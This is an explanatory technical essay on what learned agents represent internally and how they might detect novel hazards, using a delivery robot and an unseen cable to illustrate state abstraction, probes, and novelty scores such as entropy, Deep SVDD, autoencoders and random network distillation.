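# Goal-independent representations in learned agents and the recognition of novel hazards

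## What the question is and the terms it uses

A goal-independent representation is a pattern of activity inside a learned system that tracks a feature of the surroundings, whether or not that feature is relevant to the system's current goal. Researchers in robot safety and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, disagree about how much a system needs such representations. The question matters in practice when a system encounters an unfamiliar hazard, because training cannot have rewarded the system for attending to something that was never in the training.

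Suppose a delivery robot works in the corridors of a large building and earns reward only for reaching its target. It uses a camera and a moisture sensor to detect walls, the direction of the target and wet floor. One day an exposed electrical cable lies across its path, and the robot never encountered a cable in training.

For the robot to notice the cable, the cable must first change what the sensors deliver. A robot whose only sensor measures distance at knee height would get no signal from a cable on the floor, however sophisticated its processing. The change must then persist through the processing between camera and wheels. Something in the robot has to compare the result with what the robot met before, and something has to connect it with harm. Even then, the robot stops only if that connection affects its movements.

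### Terms

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. The agents discussed here all learned their behaviour. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Reward is the number that training tries to maximise. In the standard picture, training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less than early ones (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Reward is part of the training procedure, so a robot trained with a reward for delivering parcels need not contain any idea of delivering parcels.

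The policy is now mostly a neural network, a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results on. The first layer takes in camera pixels, the last produces motor commands, and training adjusts the weights. If a corridor with a cable and the same corridor without one produce identical lists at some layer, any later layer that works only from that list will give the same output for both. In practice the lists will more often be very close than identical. To respond differently to the cable, the later layers would then have to magnify a small difference, though nothing in training favored weights that do so.

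A representation is the pattern in such a list that stands for something in the agent's surroundings. Echchahed and Castro treat it as the output of an encoder, a function φ that turns an observation o into a shorter vector x = φ(o), from which the rest of the network computes the action. A feature of the surroundings is task-relevant if it changes which action is best, or how much reward follows, in the task the agent was trained on. The target's direction is task-relevant, while wetness is only if wet floor made such a difference during training. A state abstraction is a mapping that merges situations, and a categorical representation is an internal state that treats many different inputs as one kind of thing, such as "obstacle". What a network merges can also depend on how it is trained. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee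 and Chung (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on one maze by different methods, and the networks grouped the places in it differently.

Inspecting a layer's numbers doesn't reveal what they represent, so researchers use probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact out of a network's internal activity, usually by taking a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant. To learn whether the robot's network registers cables, engineers would record its activity in corridors with and without them, label the recordings and fit a probe to predict the labels. Raw accuracy can be misleading, because if cables appear in 10% of the recordings, a probe that always predicts "no cable" is right 90% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this with a measure called recovery, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy on recordings not used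 to fit it and maj is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. A cable probe with 95% accuracy would have a recovery of (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.5.

Even if an outside reader can recover the fact perfectly, the robot's own later layers may not use it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies robot policies that work from camera images and verbal instructions (vision-language-action models, or VLAs). It points out that claims about what a network "represents" range from the weak claim that someone can extract a correlated signal to the strong claim that editing the signal changes what the model does.

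Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it is used in. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to fly at night. It also remarks that the field has no agreed, precise definition of an "out-of-distribution" input. The cable example shows the difficulty. A building with cables on every floor differs as a whole from the training buildings, but one cable on one afternoon may just be a rare event that finite training happened to miss. Novelty is a simpler notion. It is a difference between the present situation and everything met in training. A novelty score is a number computed from an observation or an internal state that should be high when the situation is new.

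A world model is an internal model that predicts what follows from each action in each state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The paper distinguishes this from a looser usage in which any representation of the surroundings counts. In the looser sense, a robot that represents the cable accurately has a world model even if it does not predict what happens when a wheel runs over the cable.

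A hazard is something that can cause serious harm, whether or not it is new. *EMBGuard* (2026), a work on guardrails for robots and other embodied agents, treats the hazard as the object or condition, not the injury it might cause, and its examples include a wet floor and an exposed wire. Hazards are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If every training target stood at the end of a corridor, a robot may have learned the wrong goal of driving to corridor ends, and it will do so skilfully even when the target stands halfway along. The robot that runs over the cable may have the intended goal, so its failure need not be goal misgeneralisation.

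### Present, new, dangerous

"The robot noticed the cable" can mean that the robot registered that something was there, that it registered that the thing was new, or that it recognised a danger. The robot can do one of these without doing the next.

Suppose the cable shows up in the camera image as a dark line and changes the network's activity much as the joint between two floor tiles does. A probe could distinguish this corridor from an empty one, so the robot has registered that something is there. But it has crossed thousands of tile joints, so nothing in its network marks the line as unfamiliar, and it drives on.

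A detector added to the robot could compare each observation with a store of earlier ones and raise an alarm when it finds nothing similar. The cable would set it off, but so would a balloon, a pink doormat or a newly painted wall. A high novelty score carries no information about harm. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that their drone is less likely to collide with something after failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than after failing to detect a nearby tree. Familiar things can also be dangerous. The robot's training included wet floors from the beginning, and it may sense them daily without having any internal state that represents people slipping, because its reward never depended on anyone's safety.

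Some engineers build the separation into the machine. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) gave a drone a fast detector that compares observations with past experience. When the detector flags an anomaly, a slower language model assesses whether it is a hazard and whether the drone should divert, since many anomalies are harmless. They describe a landing zone covered in burning debris. The drone's controller tracks position and velocity, and by those measures the landing is feasible, but the controller does not represent the debris that makes it dangerous.

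Some recent evidence on robot models suggests that a model can also register a hazard internally without avoiding it. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three vision-language-action (VLA) models about 1,500 videos of household scenes in which a robot causes visible harm, such as starting a kitchen fire, together with the instruction to complete the household task. They measured how unusual the frame-to-frame change in each model's activity was compared with calm frames from before any harm was visible. The measure peaked in the parts that handle vision and language as the harm came into view, while the parts that generate actions responded less. For selected frames, they also computed the robot arm's first predicted movement, which was towards the danger in most settings.

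When Vo and Phung controlled for moving objects and changes in appearance, the vision and language effect near the moment of harm shrank to about a third of its original size, so much of it was probably a response to motion on the screen. They also did not compare the models' movements with those in calm scenes, so it is unclear whether the sight of harm changed the models' behaviour at all. They decline to call unusual internal activity a recognition of danger.

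### Two meanings of "goal-independent"

People call a representation goal-independent either because the network learned it without a reward or because it keeps enough information to support good action under any goal. These two reasons have little to do with each other. In their table of design choices for learning systems, Echchahed and Castro list reward-based or reward-free training separately from single-task or multi-task representations.

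A representation learned without reward can still be useless for some goals. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained encoders without reward on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. One encoder learned to infer which action had led from one moment to a later one. The paddle's position helps with this task, but the fruit's does not, because the player does not control the fruit. The encoder's representation captured the fruit's position poorly, and agents that used it to learn the game learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. Rakelly and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that fails to represent the colour of a traffic light. A robot's encoder trained in the same way could miss an exposed cable, because the robot's actions do not affect the cable until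 the robot touches it.

Conversely, it seems possible for an agent to learn a representation by pursuing some goals that is also usable for others. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, regardless of how it was trained. In principle, an accurate world model can be used to plan for any well-defined goal. The proof covers only environments that the agent observes completely, and the agent may still not know about rare transitions.

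Some representations are goal-independent in both senses. Rakelly and colleagues also studied an objective that trains the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the next representation from the current one and the action taken. They prove that the resulting representation suffices for every reward function. But the proof assumes training data in which every state has some chance of appearing, and the robot's data contained no cables. The proof therefore covers any goal, but only in the world the agent learned from. The cable changes that world without changing the goal, and Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. So a representation could be goal-independent in both senses and still be unable to represent the cable.

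### Two opposed answers

On one view, tracking only what matters is both efficient and sufficient. Echchahed and Castro give the usual reasons why it is efficient: a driving agent gains nothing from the colour of the buildings, surplus information slows learning, and an agent that ignores the incidental look of one city should find it easier to drive in another. An earlier philosophical version of this view comes from Rodney Brooks, who argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model and that loops of perception and action can produce intelligent behaviour without explicit internal representations. Trained agents do appear to leave some information out. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports on an agent whose goals could offer several ways to succeed. Probes of parts of its network found no trace of the facts relevant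 to options the agent might not have been pursuing at the time.

The claim that this is enough for safety is harder to defend, but there is a serious argument for it. Anything new that can spoil the task will show up in how the task goes, and an alarm about anything else is a nuisance. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) builds a detector on this principle. The detector monitors the robot's costs in new surroundings, so that only changes relevant to the task trigger it, and it has statistical guarantees on the rates of false alarms and misses. A balloon in the corridor would not trigger it. Its weakness is that it depends on how cost is defined. If the delivery robot's cost counts only late parcels, a cable that gives a passer-by a shock while the parcels arrive on time raises no alarm.

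The opposing view is that nobody can know in advance what will matter. *Representation Learning* (2012), a widely read review, says it is often hard to determine beforehand which features a task will need, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks. It recommends separating the underlying factors in the data and discarding as little information as is practical. Safety concerns give this view some support, since designers cannot list every obstacle a robot will meet. But such a representation is large. Rakelly and colleagues note that the representation they proved sufficient for every reward must keep everything predictable, whether or not it is relevant, and they conjecture that no smaller one would serve all goals equally well.

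Much of the disagreement is about how closely new hazards resemble the things an agent already had reason to track. The robot may steer round a thick coil of cable because it looks enough like a low wall, without recognizing that the coil is new or needing to. But what it learned for its old task won't help it avoid a thin flat cable that looks like a tile joint.

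## What an agent trained on one task keeps in its internal state

A robot that treats a flat cable as a tile joint is grouping different things together, as every learner must. No two camera images match pixel for pixel, so an agent that treated each one as unique could never use what it learned before. Reinforcement learning has an exact theory of which situations an agent can merge without losing reward. The theory gives only the minimum set of distinctions an agent must keep, and trained networks often keep more.

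### Which situations an agent can merge

The standard mathematical model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set of actions, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of then reaching state s′, and a discount factor γ for later rewards. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman define a state abstraction as a function φ from S to a set of abstract states. φ merges states s₁ and s₂ when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂).

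Abstractions differ in what two states must share before φ merges them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes an ordering in which the coarsest abstraction merges all states with the same best action. It would merge a state where the robot's target is ten metres ahead in a corridor with one where the target is forty metres ahead, because driving forward is best in both. This discards the distance and all other information about how well the robot is doing.

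A finer abstraction also preserves value, either for the best action alone or for every action. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The difference between the two kinds of abstraction matters for hazards, as a small grid world from Walsh and colleagues helps show. Besides its position, their agent has a colour number and a counter, and it can raise either at any time. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while raising the colour carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Neither action helps the agent reach its goal. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour and both position coordinates. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, and one that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal coordinate.

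The colour in this example affects only how bad a pointless action would be, and many hazards are like that. Suppose a corridor has an open stairwell on the right, and the robot always does best to pass on the left. An internal state that keeps only the best action and its value can be the same for this corridor and for one where turning right would only waste two seconds. If a cart then blocks the left side, the robot can't tell from that state whether turning right would lead to a fall or a short delay.

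Walsh and colleagues also restate the result that planning over merged states gives an optimal plan for the original task under every abstraction they consider except the coarsest. The coarsest merges states that share a best action, even when their values are very different, so the planner computes wrong values for the actions that lead to them. Knowing the best action in every state is therefore enough to act well, but it may not be enough to work out a good policy.

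The finest of the standard abstractions is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as an equivalence relation ~ such that, whenever s ~ s′, two conditions hold for every action a:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

If two states s and s′ are equivalent, taking the same action a in either one gives the same probability of moving into each group C of equivalent states: Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), where both sums run over the states u in C.

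Two states can be merged only if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. Because the second condition refers to the groups themselves, the requirement covers every future step of the task. Two corridors that look equally good now can't be merged if one of them leads to a dead end ten moves later. A relation that merges nothing also meets both conditions, so the relation of interest is the coarsest one that meets them.

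Even bisimulation depends on the goal, because its definition includes the reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a relation that tracks the location and dirtiness of the dishes in a room but ignores the wallpaper. Similarly, if the robot is rewarded only for deliveries and a live cable doesn't slow it down, the coarsest bisimulation treats a corridor with the cable the same as one without it.

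Real tasks rarely satisfy such conditions exactly. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work showing that small violations cause only a bounded loss of performance. Its own test for agents built on language models is tied more directly to the task. Under this test, a summary of the history is good enough if a fixed agent performs as well with the summary as without it.

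### Keeping the value can lose the action

Two quantities are called value. Q*(s, a) gives one number for each action, and V*(s) is the highest of those numbers. An abstraction that keeps all the Q* values also keeps the best action, which is the one with the highest number, but an abstraction that keeps only V* may lose it. For example, a robot five metres to the left of its target has the same V* as one five metres to the right, but the two need to drive in opposite directions.

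Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study this problem in agents that receive a goal as an input and compress it before choosing an action. Their simplest case is an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left or right and loses 1 for every step away from its goal g. The optimal value from position s is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of −2.71, whether it is to the left or the right. A representation that stores only the distance |s − g| is therefore enough to predict value perfectly. But it gives the goals s + 1 and s − 1 the same code, although one requires a step right and the other a step left. A policy that receives only this code cannot learn which way to step, even with further training.

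For the general case, they measure what is missing with conditional mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing would reduce uncertainty about another, given what is already known. Let S be the state, G the goal, A the best action, V the optimal value and Z the compressed goal. The action gap is Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z), the information about the best action that the full goal contains and Z lacks. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if Z preserves the value exactly, then

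Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term is how much knowing the full goal would reduce uncertainty about the action for someone who already knew the value. The second is how much of that uncertainty Z resolves. On the number line, if the goal is equally likely to be on either side at a given distance, the first term is one bit and the distance code resolves none of it, so the agent would choose the correct direction half the time.

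The experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with a gripper and two cubes, small enough to compute every optimal value and action exactly. Across a library of goal representations, success followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap. A code with only the directions to the goal, and no distances, tended to work, while one with only the optimal value did not.

The effect also appeared in larger simulated tasks in which a robot moves cubes. An existing method learned its compressed goals by predicting value, and Hyeon and colleagues replaced these with goals learned by predicting actions. Success on the hardest version of one cube task rose from 1% to 28%, averaged over eight training runs. In a version with camera images, it rose from 5% to 53%, averaged over three runs. The old method's value estimates rose reliably along good paths towards the goal, so they did not cause its low success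 rates.

On the three-cube task, agents using the action-based code succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 23% for agents that received the whole goal uncompressed and 24% for agents whose code had to allow reconstruction of the goal. This supports the view that surplus information hurts performance, although on the two-cube task a simpler method that didn't compress the goal did better than all three, at 69%. The experiments compress only the goal, and the agent still receives its surroundings in full. They show that value can be the wrong thing to preserve, but they don't measure what information about a corridor a robot's network loses.

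### Wet floor and the cable

Suppose the delivery robot has four binary inputs that vary during training: wall ahead, wall on the left, target on the left or right, and wet floor. They can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. If a wet floor never changes the value of any action, each wet observation can be merged with the matching dry one, which leaves 8 states. If a wet floor slows the wheels but driving on is still best, the values differ, and an abstraction that preserves value must distinguish wet from dry. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can still merge them. With three possible actions, it needs at most three states, one for each action.

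These numbers show what the robot could merge without doing worse at its task, but its network may not merge anything. The first layer starts with random weights, so wetness affects its activity before any training, and training creates pressure to suppress that effect only where it disturbs the outputs. A later layer can cancel the effect while the early layers stay as they were. A probe might then detect wetness in the first layer even if the robot has never reacted to a wet floor.

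Now add a fifth input for exposed cable, which was zero in every training observation. Unit j in the first layer computes

z_j = b_j + w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + w_j3·x₃ + w_j4·x₄ + w_j5·x₅,

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights and b_j is a constant. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the training error L changes with that weight. By the chain rule, the gradient for the cable weight is

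∂L/∂w_j5 = (∂L/∂z_j) · x₅.

Since x₅ was always zero, the weight's gradient was zero at every step, and the weight stayed at its random starting value. This is true for any reward and any length of training, and would also be true if the network were learning to predict its surroundings instead of earning reward.

The robot may therefore still respond to the cable. When x₅ becomes 1 for the first time, the input to each first-layer unit shifts up or down by a random amount, and the later layers process a pattern they were never trained on. The robot might brake, speed up or carry on. The theory of abstraction can't be used to predict which, because values and actions were compared only for the 16 observations without the cable.

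Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Gradients counteract this for weights that the task needs, but the cable weight has no gradient to restore it. If decay removes a fraction 0.0001 of the weight per step, then after 50,000 steps the weight is 0.9999^50,000 of its starting value, or about 0.7%. A weight that began at 0.5 is now about 0.0034, so a cable will have almost no effect on the unit.

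That result depends on the training settings. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step removes a fraction of the weight equal to the learning rate multiplied by a decay coefficient. Halvagal and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0003. If the coefficient were 0.01, each step would remove a fraction of 0.000003, and about 86% of the weight would survive 50,000 steps. So how much the cable disturbs the robot can depend on a setting chosen without cables in mind.

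Training strengthens the agent's response to walls because walls change the best action. It can suppress the response to wet floor, because wet floor was present during training and could be adjusted for. A detector that reads only the merged states could not then recover the wet floor. Training neither strengthens nor suppresses the response to the cable.

A robot with a camera has no separate input for cables. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a multiple of the input it saw, so training leaves the weights unadjusted only for patterns that no combination of training images contains. A cable has edges, a dark colour and a roughly constant width, as do door frames, shadows and tile joints, so units that respond to those features will partly respond to the cable. In networks that scan an image with small filters, ordinary images probably cover every pattern a first-layer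 filter can distinguish. The zero-gradient argument then applies deeper in the network, to the outgoing weights of any unit whose output was zero throughout training.

Familiar features can also combine into an unfamiliar danger. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes an agent that had trained in a huge variety of simulated landscapes. These included drops, but no pit that it could not climb out of. The agent's designers then gave it a task in which an inescapable chasm separated it from an object it had to approach. The agent needed to build a ramp across, but it fell in and stayed there.

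### Measurements inside trained agents

Measurements confirm that trained networks can keep information they weren't trained to keep. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) compared image networks that had the same architecture but were trained in eight different ways. One learned by reinforcement to control a simulated rodent in four tasks, such as jumping gaps and searching a maze. The other seven were trained on the rodent's camera images. Three of them learned to predict reward, task and orientation respectively, one learned to predict all three, two learned to reconstruct the image in different ways, and one learned to judge whether two images were consecutive. The comparison also included untrained networks with random weights.

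The rodent's network had the most complex representation of the trained networks, though it should have had the simplest if reward strips a representation down to essentials. Lindsay and colleagues counted how many independent directions of variation they needed to account for 85% of the variance in each network's last layer. They needed 22 for the rodent's network and between 1.33 (for predicting reward) and 10.67 (for reconstructing images) for the other trained networks. Simple classifiers could read the current task from the rodent's network well, and the rodent's orientation and expected reward fairly well. Classifiers could also identify the task well from the untrained networks, and the earliest layers were similar across most kinds of training, so these layers seem to pass on much of the image whatever the objective is.

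In the same study, training removed information from a network. The network was trained to predict the rodent's next movement from the rodent's camera and its sense of its own body position, and it learned to reduce the activity of its visual part to zero. Body position alone predicted the movement about as well. The rodent still needed vision for its tasks, probably to choose where to go over longer periods, but vision didn't help predict the next movement. A penalty on large weights may have contributed to the shutdown.

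This comparison is several years old and included only one network trained by reinforcement, compared with three of each other kind. The rodent also had four tasks and a body with 38 movement controls, so it needed more information than a robot that steers along a corridor. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reward training always produces a poor representation. The amount of information an agent keeps seems to depend on what its task requires.

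Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, separated seeing a thing from using it. Their agents learned to reach an invisible target in a simple maze, where a pink wall in the middle sometimes blocked a shortcut and was otherwise absent. Each agent trained with a fixed probability p of finding the shortcut open, so agents with a low p saw the wall often and had few chances to use the shortcut. The researchers measured how strongly each unit in an agent's memory layer responded to the wall by mapping the unit's activity across the maze with the wall present and absent, then taking the difference between the maps.

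Early in training, this difference shrank in most agents while the network was learning to encode position. It shrank less in agents that saw the wall more often, so exposure helped preserve the information. But later, the agents that learned to use the shortcut reliably overtook them. Agents with p of 0.3 or more eventually used an open shortcut nearly every time, and their average scores tended to rise above 20, roughly the level at which the two maps look clearly different. Agents with p = 0.1 used it about half the time.

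For the delivery robot, this suggests that having to steer around wet floors would build a stronger representation of wetness than passing them every day. This interpretation has two problems. The pink wall was always useful to the agent, so the experiment had no truly irrelevant landmark. Also, agents that take the shortcut travel different routes when the wall is absent. Liu and Borisyuk found elsewhere in the same study that the memory layer encodes the planned route, so part of the rise in the scores may reflect the route.

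The information in an agent's network may also depend on what the agent is currently doing. The 2021 agent that fell into the chasm received goals it could meet in more than one way, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one. Its designers recorded activity from three parts of its network over 30,000 episodes and arranged the recordings from each part into clusters on a two-dimensional map. They then used each recording's cluster to predict whether a given fact was true. They counted the fact as present if the predictions' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy when the fact is true and the accuracy when it is false, was at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

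By this test, the agent's memory showed whether it was holding an object and whether it was in a rewarding state, even though it never received the reward as an input. The network's activity also showed when the agent had correctly assessed the relations that made up the option it had achieved. When the test included the relations from every option in the goal, none of the three parts passed. The number of options in the goal could be read from the part that processes the goal, but no longer from the part that combines the goal with memory.

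*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* interprets this as a good but focused understanding of the world. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests, because assessing every relation in a goal is a harder test than assessing those in one option, and a fact that scores 0.75 on a coarse map is not absent from the network. A probe fitted directly to the activity might have found more. The agent had also trained on a very wide range of goals, so its narrow focus can't have come from having only one task. If the result holds up, an agent can know how to use a fact for one purpose and still hold little information about it in its internal state while pursuing another.

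The most recent of these comparisons shows that the task and the reward alone don't determine what a network keeps. Halvagal and colleagues trained two nearly identical networks on the same maze. One learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and also estimates value. Both solved the maze, which had six left-or-right choices between start and goal.

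Some places in the maze are symmetric, meaning that they pose the same problem once the directions are renamed. For example, the goal may be up and then right from one place, and right and then up from another. Ordinary bisimulation cannot merge such places because it compares the effects of the same action in both. MDP homomorphisms are broader and can merge them because they allow actions to be renamed. Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar each network's activity was across symmetric places and across places with the same best action. The DQN network represented symmetric places alike but showed little similarity between places that merely shared a best action, while the PPO network showed the opposite pattern.

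The two groupings overlap little enough for a meaningful comparison. Of all pairs of places, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Although 62% of the symmetric pairs also share a best action, only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric. DQN and PPO also gather their training data differently, so the researchers trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does. On a smaller maze, this network grouped places as DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective causes the difference.

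A delivery company could therefore have two robots with identical records but different internal states, and their behaviour in familiar corridors would not reveal the difference. A robot trained like the PPO network might group a wet corridor with a dry one because both require driving forward, while one trained like the DQN network might separate them if wet floor delayed deliveries. The pattern was less clear outside the maze. When the researchers trained both algorithms to balance a pole on a cart, both networks grouped situations by action, and only DQN also grouped mirror images. In the video game Pong, DQN grouped mirror images only slightly.

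Halvagal and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects later learning. They trained agents on one of three Atari games and then on another, in all six combinations. Earlier training raised DQN's average score in five of the six, though often by less than the variation between episodes or runs, and lowered PPO's in five of the six. DQN's score fell by half in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. The researchers have not yet trained PPO to group symmetric situations, so DQN may transfer better for some other reason.

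## How an agent can compute that something is new

The way a network groups situations also limits what a novelty detector attached to it can find. Like the network's later layers, a detector attached to a single layer cannot distinguish two corridors that the layer represents identically.

### What a detector cannot separate

Let φ(o) be the internal state that an observation o produces, and let D be any function that turns this state into a novelty score.

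Suppose φ(o₁) = φ(o₂).

Then D(φ(o₁)) = D(φ(o₂)), because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

If o₁ is an ordinary corridor and o₂ contains a cable, the detector D will raise an alarm for both or for neither, whatever its design, size or training.

Near-merging, which is more common, causes a similar problem. Suppose a detector's score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the internal state. Then

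|D(φ(o₁)) − D(φ(o₂))| ≤ L · ‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖.

If L = 2 and two states are 0.01 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.02. If the scores of ordinary corridors vary by 0.5, the engineers cannot set a threshold that picks out the cable.

Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied weather-station rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so checking a single reading cannot reveal the fault. The methods he compared use readings from nearby gauges. They work well when blocked gauges are scattered at random but poorly when a large cluster of gauges fails together.

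An agent's designers can similarly avoid this limit by giving the detector an input other than φ(o), such as the raw camera image, an earlier layer that still carries the difference, or a second network trained separately. A detector that reads a sequence of internal states can also separate the two corridors if they lead to different states a moment later, but the wheel may already be on the cable by then.

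An agent with full access to the observation still has to determine which differences should count. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which kinds of novelty matter. They also discuss models that learn the probability of every possible image so that improbable ones can be flagged. These models have assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to the images they learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned probabilities.

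### Scores that read the agent's own network

The cheapest novelty score uses the policy's output. The last layer produces one number for each action, called a logit and written ℓ_a here, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(ℓ_a) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b).

One score is 1 − max_a π(a | s), which is high when no action has a high probability. Another is the entropy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Both can detect a new situation in which the policy gives similar probabilities to several actions.

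But an undecided policy is not the same as a new situation. Suppose the robot comes to a familiar junction where two routes are equally short, and gives each a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. At the cable, suppose its logits are 6 for driving forward and 2 each for left and right. The probability of driving forward is then 0.96 and the entropy is about 0.26 bits, so the familiar junction gets a higher novelty score than the cable.

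Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, −2 and −2 give the same probabilities as 6, 2 and 2, although the first set may reflect much weaker evidence for driving forward. The maximum logit keeps this information.

Researchers have studied these scores mostly in image classifiers, as part of open-set recognition, where a classifier has to sort images into the categories it learned and also identify images from categories that were absent from training. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat, but the network still accepted "fooling images" as members of known categories. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the maximum probability and the maximum logit are nonetheless strong baselines when the classifier is accurate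 on its known categories, and that the maximum logit has performed better. A policy's logits stand for actions, so a high logit means that the policy favors an action such as driving forward, regardless of what is in the corridor.

Other scores use the position of the internal state, regardless of which action it favours. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network to map ordinary observations close to a fixed point c. Training minimises the average of ‖φ(o) − c‖² over those observations, where φ(o) is the network's output for observation o, usually with a penalty on large weights. The same squared distance is the novelty score. The network could reduce the average distance to zero by mapping every possible input to c, which would make the detector useless. Designers guard against this, for example by leaving out the constant that each unit normally adds to its weighted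 sum.

A single centre suits one compact group of observations. When ordinary experience falls into several groups, a detector can measure the distance from a new observation to the nearest stored example. *AIBL* (2026) describes a system that learns from stored cases and treats an observation as novel if its similarity to everything in active memory falls below a threshold. The system then stores that observation separately instead of blending it with ordinary experience.

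Distances between representations can reveal that a situation is new even when the policy is confident. But this depends on the network keeping relevantly different inputs far apart, and a network trained for one task may have compressed those differences. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, attribute missed anomalies partly to networks often giving unfamiliar inputs nearly the same representation as familiar ones. They also show that more training can worsen detection. When pick-up trucks were the anomaly, detection deteriorated while the network was still improving at its training task.

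### Scores that go back to the observation

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an observation o and a decoder that is trained to rebuild it. Training makes the reconstruction error, ‖o − Dec(Enc(o))‖², small for ordinary observations, so a high error should indicate something the networks never learned to rebuild. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, compute a variant inside an agent that learns from images, 1 − SSIM(o, ô), where ô is the rebuilt image and SSIM is a standard measure of image similarity. They add this score to the reward to draw the agent towards unfamiliar situations, but a cautious robot could use the same score as a signal to stop.

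Reconstruction avoids this limit even if the encoder gives the two corridors the same representation. The decoder then produces the same image for both, perhaps a corridor with a tile joint, but the detector compares that image with the actual one, which contains a cable.

Small objects remain a problem because the error is averaged over the whole image. In an invented example, a cable 2 pixels wide and 40 long covers 80 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 grey image. If the decoder is wrong by 0.5 at each of these 80 pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1) and perfect elsewhere, the mean squared error is 80 × 0.25 / 7,056, or about 0.003. A familiar carpet whose texture the decoder blurs, with an error of 0.1 at every pixel, scores 0.01, so it appears more than three times as novel as the cable. An autoencoder can also fail in the opposite way, by learning to copy so well that it reconstructs the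 cable too.

Random network distillation uses two networks that both take the observation as input. One, f, has fixed random weights. The other, g, learns to match f's arbitrary outputs on the observations the agent meets. The novelty score is ‖g(o) − f(o)‖², which tends to be higher for unfamiliar observations because g can learn to match f only where it has data.

The toy robot's cable input shows why this can work. Suppose f computes 2x₁ + 3x₅, where x₁ is a familiar input and x₅ is the exposed cable. Training brings g's weight for x₁ to 2, but the weight for x₅ gets no gradient and stays at its starting value of, say, 0.5. The score is zero in every ordinary corridor and jumps to (0.5 − 3)² = 6.25 when the cable appears. Weight decay could erase an ordinary robot's response to the cable, but here it would push the score up towards 9, because it shrinks only the weights in g.

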